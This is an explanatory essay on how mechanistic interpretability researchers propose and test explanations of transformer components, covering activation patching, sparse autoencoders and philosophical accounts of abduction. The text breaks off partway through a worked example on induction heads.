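# How explanations of neural networks are proposed: expert judgement and automated hypothesis generation in mechanistic interpretability

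## What a mechanistic explanation claims and how it is tested

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Engineers choose its layout and training data, but the training process sets its constants, called parameters. The finished network may translate French or complete a sentence correctly without anybody knowing what steps it takes. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find those steps. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) likens the work to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software. It divides the work into decomposition (taking a trained network apart), description (explaining what the parts compute) and validation (checking the explanation by experiment). It defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanism to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal,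 such as controlling it.

The mechanism need not resemble the way a person would do the task. One small transformer learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, and they had to think of it before they could test for it.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. In between, each position in the text has its own vector, hundreds of numbers long in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one, and each layer changes that vector by adding to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in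 *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention heads add and f(l) is what its MLP layer adds (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron).

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and the stream itself does no processing. Because the stream is a sum, the output of a head in layer 2 can reach a head in layer 9 without passing through the layers between. A researcher can also examine what any single term contributed to the final logits.

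Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from them to the stream. The query and key matrices (QK) determine the weights, and the value and output matrices (OV) determine what the head copies from each position. Elhage and colleagues show that these two pairs of matrices are separable, which limits what a head can do. Suppose a single head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the head copies the same information from "keep" in both cases. The head must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this sort in real heads. This is a good reason not to propose that one such head tells the two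 idioms apart. Architectural knowledge is knowledge of this kind, about what each part can and cannot compute given how it is built and connected.

MLP layers work on one position at a time. Each multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. MLP layers don't move information between positions, so if the vector at the end of a sentence reflects a name at the beginning, some attention head carried that information there. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this work, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer. Each of these 144 heads and 12 MLP layers is a component, a part of the network that researchers can study separately.

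### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron is one entry in the vector between the two matrices of an MLP layer, and its value on a given input is its activation. Researchers at first hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, and some neurons do seem to respond specifically to French text or to Base64-encoded text. But many respond to several unrelated things, and a single neuron may fire for both French and Base64. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property a direction across many neurons. This works reasonably well as long as few of the properties are present at once. Researchers therefore use the term "feature" for a direction or unit in the activations that they take to stand for one property of the input or output.

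To find such directions they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a longer vector f(h), most of whose entries are zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from f(h). Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f(h)‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The first term punishes bad reconstruction, the second punishes having many active entries, and λ sets the balance. Each entry of f(h) is then a candidate feature. The rebuilding is far from perfect. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, Sharkey and colleagues report, the model's language-modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Nor does the field have a satisfying formal definition of a feature, even though the SAE exists to find them.

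A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. The textbook example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Elhage and colleagues found it in a two-layer model. Given "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", where the name splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", the model should continue with "urs". A first-layer head records at the position of "urs" that the preceding token was "D". When "D" appears again, a second-layer head attends to the position with that record and raises the logit of "urs". Such an explanation identifies the components and describes what each one does, in an order that the architecture permits.

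### Where a behaviour happens and what happens there

That account of induction contains two sorts of claim. Localisation identifies which components matter for a behaviour, while a role description states, in words or code, what a component or feature computes. A component can be localised without its role being known. For example, a model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Suppose that setting one head's output to zero makes the model much less likely to predict "Rome". This shows that the head matters, but not what it contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the activations on this prompt hold several pieces of information at once: the sentence is English, the landmark is the Colosseum, and the statement is about a location. The head might have supplied any of these, and removing it would have hurt the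 prediction in each case. The first MLP layer of GPT-2 is a real example of a component that matters without its role being clear, because it strongly influences the output whatever the task. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set aside the large effects they measured in the earliest layers.

Writing a role description involves proposing a hypothesis and then testing it. Rai and colleagues give the example of a researcher who notices that a certain attention head lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to, and proposes that the head's job is to suppress copying. If so, removing the head should make the suppression disappear. If it doesn't, the researcher needs another hypothesis. The experiment can't begin without a hypothesis, but it is the same wherever the hypothesis came from. Sharkey and colleagues accordingly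 treat every description as a candidate until it has survived validation. They add that a description should preferably cover both what makes a component active and what its activity causes.

Finding the components of a circuit is better understood than working out what they mean. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) note that researchers can state the search for a circuit rigorously as an optimisation problem, whereas interpreting its components typically takes a great deal of manual work. Researchers can also start by writing down algorithms that might solve the task, then use software to look for them in the network. However, Sun and Toneva call the process of proposing candidate algorithms "highly ad hoc", and for a complicated task it may be unclear how to write down even one.

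### Observing activations

Several tools show what is in a network without changing it. For a neuron or feature, a researcher runs a large corpus through the model, collects the passages with the highest activations, and looks for what these top-activating examples share. Under one set of instructions that Rai and colleagues quote, human judges were to mark a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. Such a rule may not fit the many weaker activations, and it doesn't describe how the neuron affects the output.

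The natural way to display an attention head is its attention pattern, a grid of the weights from each token to each earlier one. The pattern shows which tokens the head attends to, which its QK circuit determines, but not what the head copies from them. Two heads could have identical patterns even though one promotes the token it attends to and the other suppresses it.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the residual stream at a middle layer and multiplies it by the matrix that normally produces the final logits, as though the network ended there. If the top tokens are "pancakes", "coffee" and "bread", the activation presumably encodes something about breakfast. The method assumes that middle layers use the same coding as the last one, but they don't always. In the language model BLOOM, the top token in more than half of the earlier layers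 is often just the input token. The lens also shows only information that bears on the next word. A model completing "English translation for nourriture is" may well encode that "nourriture" is French, but the lens would probably show "food" and nothing about French. Rai and colleagues caution that the results are correlational, because information can be present in an activation even if later layers don't use it.

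### Changing activations

Researchers can test whether a network uses a component by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero or with its average over many inputs. Either replacement can put the network in a state that never occurred in training, so a drop in performance may come from the unusual state rather than the loss of the component. Zero is an arbitrary value, and the average can be one that the component never produces. For example, if a component's activations are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is the centre, where no activation falls.

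Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another input, which is at least a value the network does produce. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these methods to non-experts, gives the standard illustration. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris", and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores the activations, runs it on the corrupted prompt and notes the output, then runs the corrupted prompt again with one activation replaced by its stored clean value. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the difference between the two landmarks affects the output.

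The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". Say that "Paris" leads by 3.0 on the clean prompt and by −1.0 on the corrupted one, which is to say that it trails, and that in the patched run it leads by 2.0. Zhang and Nanda divide the gain from the patch by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

(2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 75%

For this pair of prompts, patching in the clean activation at this one place was enough to move the output three quarters of the way back to its clean value.

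The 75% is not a share of the credit, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Patching the neuron's clean value into a corrupted run restores the answer completely, even though the head is still corrupted, because the clean value already contains the head's contribution. Patching the head alone restores nothing, since the word "Peace" is still missing. *PatchLens* infers from an unchanged output that the relevant information is elsewhere. This inference is unreliable, because patching the head leaves the output unchanged even though the circuit needs the head.

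The reverse experiment, which puts a corrupted activation into the clean run, tests whether a component is necessary, while the first experiment tested whether it is sufficient. In the toy circuit, the reverse experiment finds the head as well as the neuron. But it can miss a component that has a backup. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one may change little, and researchers have found backup heads that take over, usually only partly, when a main head is disabled. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the compensation was about 70% of the lost effect. The main head is still detectable in such cases, but its measured effect is smaller than it would be without the backup.

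The score can be misleading. Suppose the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" were 10 and 11 in the corrupted run, and 10 and 8 in the patched run. The difference rose from −1.0 to 2.0, a restoration of 75%, but the logit for "Paris" did not change. The patch may only have damaged whatever was producing "Rome", which is why Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the separate logits too.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of corrupted prompt. Swapping one landmark for another reveals the components that handle landmarks but not those that register that the answer should be a city, because both prompts ask for one. Zhang and Nanda compared such swaps with another method, which adds random noise to the vectors that represent the words of the subject. When they tested where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak effect in the MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps.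 They also tried to recover a circuit that Wang and colleagues had mapped in GPT-2 small. Patching one head at a time and measuring logit difference, they detected only one of the three main heads that copy the answer to the output. They concluded that the original mapping had needed both extensive manual inspection and path patching, a finer method that changes only the connection between two chosen components.

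Activation patching alone doesn't show what a component computes. To test that, the experimenter needs a hypothesis that predicts the result of a swap, as in an interchange intervention. (Some papers use this term for any activation patching, but here it has the stricter sense.) Imagine a network that receives three numbers and returns (a + b) × c, and a hypothesis that a certain activation holds the sum a + b. On the input 2, 3, 4 the network returns 20. On 1, 6, 2 it returns 14, and the sum is 7. If the hypothesis is right, transplanting the activation from the second run into the first should give 7 × 4 = 28. If the activation held only a, the result would be 16, and if it held only b, 32. The experiment can therefore distinguish between these three possibilities, whereas a patching score alone would show only that the activation matters. Causal scrubbing, a related method, tests a hypothesis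 about the whole computation by replacing every activation that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant or interchangeable. If the hypothesis is right, the network's behaviour should stay the same. Passing such tests is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be correct, as Sun and Toneva stress. They cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

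### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely a proposed circuit or explanation reproduces the behaviour of the full network. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, a researcher replaces the activations of every component outside it and compares the output with that of the intact model. If the right answer leads by 3.0 logits in the full model and by 2.7 with only the circuit intact, the circuit recovers 90% of the lead. This percentage has to be judged against the circuit's size, because a circuit that includes the whole network is perfectly faithful. Heimersheim and Nanda think recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. Researchers therefore also check whether a circuit is minimal, meaning it has no unnecessary components, and complete, meaning it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour.

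Heads that work against the right answer can make a wrong circuit score well. A circuit that includes half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may match or exceed the full model's performance. Comparing the complete output distributions exposes this error, but it also picks up many differences that nobody cares about. The calculation also ignores the descriptions attached to the components, so a circuit with every role mislabelled gets the same score as one with every role labelled correctly.

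### Networks with a known program

Ordinary trained models have no known correct explanation to check a proposed one against, so researchers build networks whose program they know in advance. RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss and colleagues published in 2021, is a small programming language whose operations match what attention heads and MLP layers can do. Tracr compiles a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer, so the role of each component is known before anyone starts to interpret it. These weights look little like trained ones. InterpBench, a benchmark that Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, narrows the gap by using transformers trained under a constraint that makes them implement a known circuit.

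Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and compare it with the right order, and two rely on counting to detect duplicates. They used RASP to hard-code each program as a transformer, then used a technique by Gupta and colleagues to produce 100 variants of each that run the same program with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could hardly distinguish sorting from counting, but comparing their internal activations could. Sun and Toneva's similarity score, which ranges from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

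An interpretation method that fails on networks like these is at fault, since the correct explanation is known. Success is weaker evidence that the method will work on language models, because a network built around a short program has a simple solution to find and a language model may not. For both kinds of network, a person or a program must propose an explanation before it can be tested. How do people and machines arrive at such hypotheses? Can the step from observations to a hypothesis, which philosophers call abduction, be written as a set of rules? And can a machine take the expert's place in making it?

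## Whether the step to an explanation can be written as rules

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the American philosopher who coined the word "abduction", held that the step from an observation to a hypothesis is a form of inference and so belongs to logic. In paraphrase, his schema runs:

- We observe a surprising fact, C.
- If A were true, we would expect C.
- So we have some reason to suspect A.

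The researcher in the previous section who proposed that an attention head suppresses copying reasoned this way. If the head did suppress copying, the lower logits would be expected, so the hypothesis is worth testing. The schema justifies no stronger conclusion.

Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the hypothesis, A, already appears in the schema's second line, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* recounts. The researcher must have thought of copy suppression before the schema applies, so the idea can't have come from the schema. Frankfurt considered treating the schema as a filter that picks out which existing ideas are worth testing. He rejected this too, because infinitely many hypotheses could account for any fact and all of them would pass. The encyclopedia answers that a hypothesis can imply a fact without explaining it, so perhaps only a handful would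 pass, but somebody would still have to think of them first.

*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, quotes Peirce describing abduction in one place as forming a hypothesis and in another as choosing one. In Gilbert Harman's "inference to the best explanation" (1965), we choose a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its competitors would. Peter Lipton later combined forming and choosing in an account where people first generate a limited set of plausible candidates and then select the best. Most modern philosophy of abduction concerns selection, but whether a machine can replace an expert depends at least as much on generation.

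### The dispute over a logic of discovery

Karl Popper denied that there could be rules for generating hypotheses. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he held that how a new idea occurs to someone is a question for psychology, and that logical analysis begins once there is a theory to test. Simon (1973), in *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?*, found it remarkable that Popper disclaims the subject of his book's title as early as page 31.

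Larry Laudan objected on different grounds in a 1980 essay on why philosophers abandoned the logic of discovery. Early modern thinkers such as Bacon and Descartes wanted a method of discovery because a method that reliably produced true theories would also have justified them. In the nineteenth century, scientists came to accept that any theory may be false and should be judged by testing its consequences. A theory's origin then had no bearing on whether to believe it, so philosophers no longer needed a logic of discovery. Rules of discovery may still be possible on this argument, but they would not justify the theories they produce. Someone who wants a program to propose explanations of a network can accept this, since the experiments that follow will justify the explanations.

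Norwood Russell Hanson thought that philosophers had given up on discovery too early. He argued in the 1950s that scientists have reasons for proposing a hypothesis, and that these differ from their reasons for accepting it. Kepler had grounds to suspect that the orbit of Mars was some curve other than a circle well before he had grounds to accept an ellipse. According to the sociologists Lynch and Coulter, Hanson blamed the neglect of the subject on the entrenched distinction between a context of discovery and a context of justification, which treated discovery as a matter of individual psychology and accident. Interpretability researchers reason as Hanson described. For example, they can know that some attention head moved a piece of information between positions without knowing which head did. This narrows down the kind of hypothesis to look for but doesn't provide one.

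Herbert Simon went further than Hanson and took a logic of discovery to be a set of standards for judging how well a procedure finds patterns in data. Whether the pattern will continue in future data is a separate question. One of his examples was a string of letters that begins ABMCDMEFM. A program could generate every possible rule and check each against the string. It would finish far sooner if it first looked for letters that recur at fixed intervals, finding the M in every third place, and then looked for neighbours in the alphabet, which accounts for the remaining letters. Both procedures are mechanical, but the second is plainly better, so norms can apply to procedures for discovery. Zytkow and Simon (1988), in *Normative systems of discovery and logic of search*, concluded that philosophers could study schemes of discovery just as they had studied criteria of justification.

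Simon and his colleagues also wrote programs that made discoveries, or at least remade them. BACON searched numerical data for quantities that stay constant. If two quantities rise together, it tries their ratio, and if one rises while the other falls, it tries their product. Here is how these rules lead to Kepler's third law, where D is a planet's distance from the sun and P the time it takes to go round, both relative to the Earth's:

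| | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

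Downes, in *Herbert Simon’s Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, credits Simon's advocacy of rational discovery with spurring philosophers to investigate it. The program BACON found Kepler's third law without being given it, which is evidence against the view that generating a hypothesis can't be reduced to rules. But BACON's designers had chosen distance and period as the variables and had built in the aim of finding a constant. When researchers gave fourteen college students the same data without saying what the numbers represented, four of them also found the law. Choosing which data to provide seems to have removed much of the difficulty.

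### Abduction as a search problem

Computer scientists have a version of abduction precise enough to prove theorems about. It has three inputs: a background theory T, the observations O, and a set H of hypotheses that the explanation may use. An explanation is a subset E of H that meets three conditions:

1. T and E are consistent, so they can be true together.
2. T and E together entail O.
3. E is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would do.

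A computer can solve this by trying every subset of H, but three hypotheses have 8 subsets and thirty have more than a billion. There is probably no general shortcut. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved in 1995 that when T is in propositional logic, where "and", "or" and "not" combine simple statements, even deciding whether any explanation exists is complete for a complexity class called Σ₂ᵖ. On standard assumptions, this makes it harder than the NP-complete problems, which already have no known efficient solution. The extra difficulty arises because checking each of the exponentially many subsets is itself a hard problem. The computer must work out whether T and E can be true together, and whether O is true whenever they are. Even if each check took one step, there would be no known efficient way to find the right subset.

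The difficulty of the search depends on what T contains. If T contains only rules of the form "if A and B, then C", hypotheses can never contradict one another, so a computer can assume all of H at once, check whether O follows, and discard any hypotheses it doesn't need. If T also includes prohibitions, which state that certain things cannot all be true, the problem becomes NP-complete. Much of an expert's knowledge of transformers consists of prohibitions, so the knowledge that eliminates bad hypotheses can also make the search harder.

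These results concern the worst case. Iser (2024), in *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery*, points out that modern solvers deal efficiently with many NP-hard problems that arise in practice. One such problem is finding a minimal set of input features that guarantees the prediction of a tree ensemble, a model made of many decision trees. Exact programs run faster on this problem than a well-known approximate method. When a researcher has a short list of ideas about one neuron, the choice of what goes into T and H matters much more than the size of the search.

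### A neuron that responds to "x"

Suppose a researcher records one neuron of an MLP layer at the last token of two tiny texts. The neuron is active at the end of "x x" and inactive at the end of "the the". These two facts are O. The researcher has three ideas about the neuron's role, and they make up H:

- D, "detects x": the neuron is active when the current token is "x".
- R, "detects rare tokens": it is active when the current token is rare in the training data.
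- C, "counts earlier x's": it is active when at least one earlier token is "x", and more strongly the more there are.

T includes the contents of the texts and the facts that "x" is a rare token and "the" a common one. With T, each of the three hypotheses entails O, because the last token of "x x" is an "x", is rare, and has an "x" before it, while none of this is true of the last token of "the the". D and R together also entail O, but that set isn't minimal. The definition therefore allows three minimal explanations and provides no way to choose among them.

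To rule out C, T must include two statements. The first is that an MLP layer works on one position at a time, which will make anybody who knows transformers suspicious of C. This isn't enough by itself, because an earlier attention head could have recorded in the vector at the last position that an "x" came before. (In a standard transformer even the first MLP layer comes after some attention heads.) The second statement is therefore that no earlier head has given this position information about the others. Given both statements, the vector that reaches the MLP layer depends only on the current token and its place in the text. Both "x x" and "the x" have "x" as their second token, so the neuron must respond identically at the end of each. But according to C it should be active at the end of "x x" and inactive at the end of "the x", so C is inconsistent with T. If either statement is removed,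 C is consistent with T again.

The researcher could instead have run "the x" through the network. If the neuron had been active on that text, C would not have entailed O with this observation added, whatever T contained. But a researcher would choose that text only with something like C already in mind.

The answer also depends on H. If the researcher had never thought of R, D would be the only explanation left after C was ruled out. This would look like a discovery about the neuron, but it would be a result of leaving R out of H. If the researcher adds L, "detects single letters", then L joins D and R, since it also entails O and is consistent with T. Further experiments won't necessarily reveal that an explanation is missing. Suppose H lacks L and the researcher tests R on "zinc zinc", taking "zinc" to be one rare token. The neuron stays inactive, which refutes R and leaves only D in H,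 although L would have predicted the same result.

### Who supplies the theory and the hypotheses

Once somebody has fixed T, O and H, a computer could carry out every step of this example. Iser argues more generally that inference to the best explanation over a fixed set of hypotheses amounts to deduction with some preferences added. Jaakko Hintikka, whose view is closer to Peirce's, instead holds that abduction is the introduction of new hypotheses. Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, accept that some classes of abductive problem can be formalised, but stress that abduction draws on knowledge from beyond the given premises. In the example, that knowledge was the two statements about the architecture and the list D, R, C. It therefore seems fair to say that the expert contributes T and H, and that abduction is mechanical once they are given.

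This division of labour isn't fixed, though, because H need not be a list written by hand. The researcher could write a template: the neuron is active when the current token, the previous token or any earlier token is "x", rare, a single letter or a digit. A program can fill in the template in all twelve ways, so H includes L even if nobody thought of it. The expert now supplies the vocabulary rather than the hypotheses. If the neuron responds to closing brackets, none of the twelve hypotheses will be right, because the vocabulary has no term for them. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reports that programs of the 1970s and 1980s such as AM and EURISKO explored the generation of new concepts. King considers it still unresolved how a machine can change its own representational language and invent concepts that its designers didn't specify.

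A language model can also fill H, with a vocabulary as large as that of its training text. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that such models produce plausible hypotheses by learned association and perform no abductive inference. They may be right, but it matters little here, because researchers can test the hypothesis "detects single letters" in the same way whatever process produced it. It matters much more whether the model tends to miss the same hypotheses that people miss.

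### Writing architectural knowledge into the theory

Researchers in other sciences have managed to write down the step to an explanation. DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s, inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra by combining a search with chemists' knowledge, written out explicitly. Adam, a robot scientist that King and colleagues built to study yeast, represented its competing hypotheses in logic, along with background biology that people had supplied. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, carried them out with laboratory robots and revised the hypotheses' probabilities. King describes it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles.

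A transformer ought to be easier to describe in rules than a yeast cell, because engineers designed it and its code specifies it completely. It is exactly true that MLP layers work on one position at a time, that no position in the language models discussed here receives information from later ones, and that no component can use the output of a later layer. The model's equations show how having separate QK and OV matrices limits what a single attention head can do. Researchers can also build architectural limits into H. Requiring every hypothesis to be a RASP program, for example, excludes many that a transformer could not implement.

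The other statement the example needed, that no earlier head had passed information about the other positions to this one, is different because it concerns what one particular network learned. The researcher can establish it only by examining that network. The weights are known exactly and, together with the code, imply everything the network will ever do, but using them as a complete T would only restate the network, which is what needed explaining. Part of an expert's skill is knowing which few of the consequences of that T are worth stating.

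Much expert knowledge also has exceptions. For instance, backup heads often take over when the main head is disabled, but not always. In ordinary logic a single exception refutes a general statement, so T would have to contain such knowledge as probabilities, which somebody would have to estimate. Somebody also has to spell out what "counts earlier x's" implies about the neuron's activity on "x x" and "the x" before a computer can derive a contradiction from it. This took one line in the example, but it would be much harder for a role such as "tracks whether the speaker is being sarcastic".

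### The best of a bad lot

The researcher who accepted D without having thought of L ran into a problem that Bas van Fraassen described in 1989. Inference to the best explanation picks the best of the hypotheses people have thought of, and these may all be false. To trust the one it picks, we would have to assume we are predisposed to think of the true explanation, which van Fraassen found implausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) sets out several replies.

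We can always add "none of the above" to the list, as Lipton suggested. If H contains D, R and "neither D nor R", at least one hypothesis must be true. But "neither D nor R" makes no definite prediction about any text, so it will rank badly as an explanation even when it is true.

Alan Musgrave and Lipton also proposed a stricter rule, under which we may infer the best explanation only if it is good enough in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has supplied a criterion for "good enough". Here interpretability has an advantage over most sciences, because researchers can run the network on as many new inputs as they like and require an explanation to predict the results. D and L predict different results for the text "q q", so a large enough set of random texts would probably show that D is wrong. But the set would have to include letters other than "x",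 and a researcher who has never thought of L has no reason to make sure that it does.

Theo Kuipers kept the comparison between hypotheses but drew a weaker conclusion from it. If D explains the data better than R, we may infer that D is closer to the truth than R, but we may not infer anything about hypotheses missing from the list. This avoids van Fraassen's objection, provided there is a workable account of closeness to the truth. But a researcher who wants to know what the neuron does learns only that one answer is closer to the truth than another.

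Chughtai and colleagues in 2023, and Stander and colleagues in 2024, studied small networks that had learned to multiply the elements of a mathematical group. The two teams proposed incompatible mechanisms, though each explanation appeared valid. Wu and colleagues then found structure in these networks that neither team had described. Their more complete account partly reconciles the two explanations, and a rule for choosing between those two could not have produced it.

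### Rules that interpretability researchers have proposed

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) open *Evaluating Explanations* with this disagreement and ask which of two competing explanations researchers should prefer. They answer with a list of explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and use them to rank mechanistic explanations that are already valid. A valid mechanistic explanation concerns the model itself, refers to real entities inside it, traces a causal chain step by step, and makes predictions that could fail.

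Most of the virtues have a mathematical definition. The accuracy of an explanation E is P(x | E), the probability it gives to the data x that it was fitted to, and its fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that became available only afterwards. Co-explanation measures how well E ties separate observations together:

log [ P(x | E) / ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | E) ]

If an explanation E gives each of two observations a probability of 1/2 but implies that they always agree, their joint probability is 1/2, while the product of their separate probabilities is 1/4. E therefore scores log₂((1/2)/(1/4)) = 1 bit for connecting them. Simplicity can mean the number of entities E posits, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures may rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that appeal to general laws of neural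 networks, though there are few such laws so far.

They take from the physicist David Deutsch the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. Formally, E is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

log P(x | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is its complexity. Imagine that "detects x" gives the recorded activations a log-probability of −10 bits and takes 20 bits to state, for a score of −30. Adding "except after a comma" improves the fit to −6 but brings the length to 32 bits, and the score drops to −38. The exception costs more than it contributes. If the same is true of every other small edit, "detects x" is hard to vary.

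All of these definitions take E as given, so the virtues are for assessing hypotheses rather than generating them. The closest to an exception is hardness to vary, because its definition relies on small edits to an explanation. A program could use such edits to produce new explanations from an old one, keeping whichever scored higher, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi use them only to judge explanations. Such a program would still need a starting explanation, and it could get stuck at "detects x" when a much better explanation was many edits away.

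Compact Proofs, the method they find most promising, also needs an explanation from elsewhere, which it converts into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. A faithful explanation allows a higher guaranteed accuracy, a shorter computation, or both. Nobody yet knows how to obtain informative guarantees for much larger models.

A virtue such as simplicity can influence which hypotheses appear if researchers build it into the method that generates them. The usual SAE penalty on active features treats simplicity as having fewer entities. Ayonrinde and colleagues replaced this count with description length in a variant called the MDL-SAE. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the change avoids undesired splitting of features and gives a principled way to choose the number of features. A different standard of simplicity thus leads to different candidate features. But the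 search still covers only directions in the network's activations, because an SAE can't return any other kind of object.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer five principles and a preliminary one about measurement. They draw these largely from the history of neuroscience and intend researchers to apply them repeatedly, in no fixed order.

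| Principle | What researchers have to settle | Does it generate hypotheses? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0. Measurement | How far the result depends on the way they measured it | No |
| 1. Explanatory object | Whether the behaviour is organised in neurons, features, circuits or larger populations | It prompts alternatives from a known list |
| 2. Use of information | Whether the network uses the information it represents | No |
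| 3. Causal role | Which operation a component performs, beyond the fact that it matters | No, it tests a role that somebody has stated |
| 4. Organisation | How the roles depend on one another | In part |
| 5. Invariance | What stays the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes | No, but it can send researchers back to principle 1 |

Principle 1 guards against assuming that a behaviour is organised at whatever level the method returned results. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, neuroscientists could still decode task information from the remaining population after excluding the individually selective neurons. Somebody who studied only the selective neurons would have missed this. The principle widens H only by reminding researchers of kinds of object they already know about.

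The causal role in principle 3 is what the previous section called a role description. Hu and colleagues use zebra finches to show why it is difficult to infer such a role from the effect of an intervention. Suddenly silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation that a component might perform, derive where and when an intervention should have effects, and check whether it does. They give no procedure for arriving at the operation.

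Principle 4 goes furthest towards generating hypotheses. Hu and colleagues give the example of a region on each side of the mouse brain whose activity predicts the animal's next movement. One side might sustain this activity alone, both might sustain it redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. This suggested that the two sides are partly redundant and that either can restore the other. A program could list possibilities of this kind. Five components in a fixed order have ten possible connections, each present or absent, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible wirings. The program could write out every one and work out which experiments would distinguish them. But it could start only after researchers had proposed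 roles for the five components, and Hu and colleagues leave that step to the researchers.

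## How experts arrive at an explanation

Researchers have been proposing roles for components for years without a written procedure. Three of their explanations come with papers detailed enough to show where the ideas came from: those of induction heads, a circuit that identifies indirect objects, and a network that does modular addition. Neel Nanda, who worked on induction heads and modular addition, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that some techniques are confirmatory and test a stated hypothesis, while others are exploratory. In exploratory work, he said, a confused researcher looks at data, forms ideas and tries them out quickly, which is fairly subjective and involves a lot of human judgement. Researchers also write their papers after they know the answer, so the published reasoning is probably tidier than the reasoning that took place.

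### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads, which continue repeated text, in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers. They started with the weights. For each pair of heads, they multiplied the matrices the first-layer head uses to add to the residual stream by those the second-layer head uses to take input from it. A large product means the second head is well placed to use the first head's output. Only one first-layer head stood out, which attended mostly to the previous token, and it affected only the keys of certain second-layer heads. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, those second-layer heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token that was about to come next.

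Architectural knowledge connects these two observations. Take two short texts in which each letter is a token:

- A B C D A
- C B A D A

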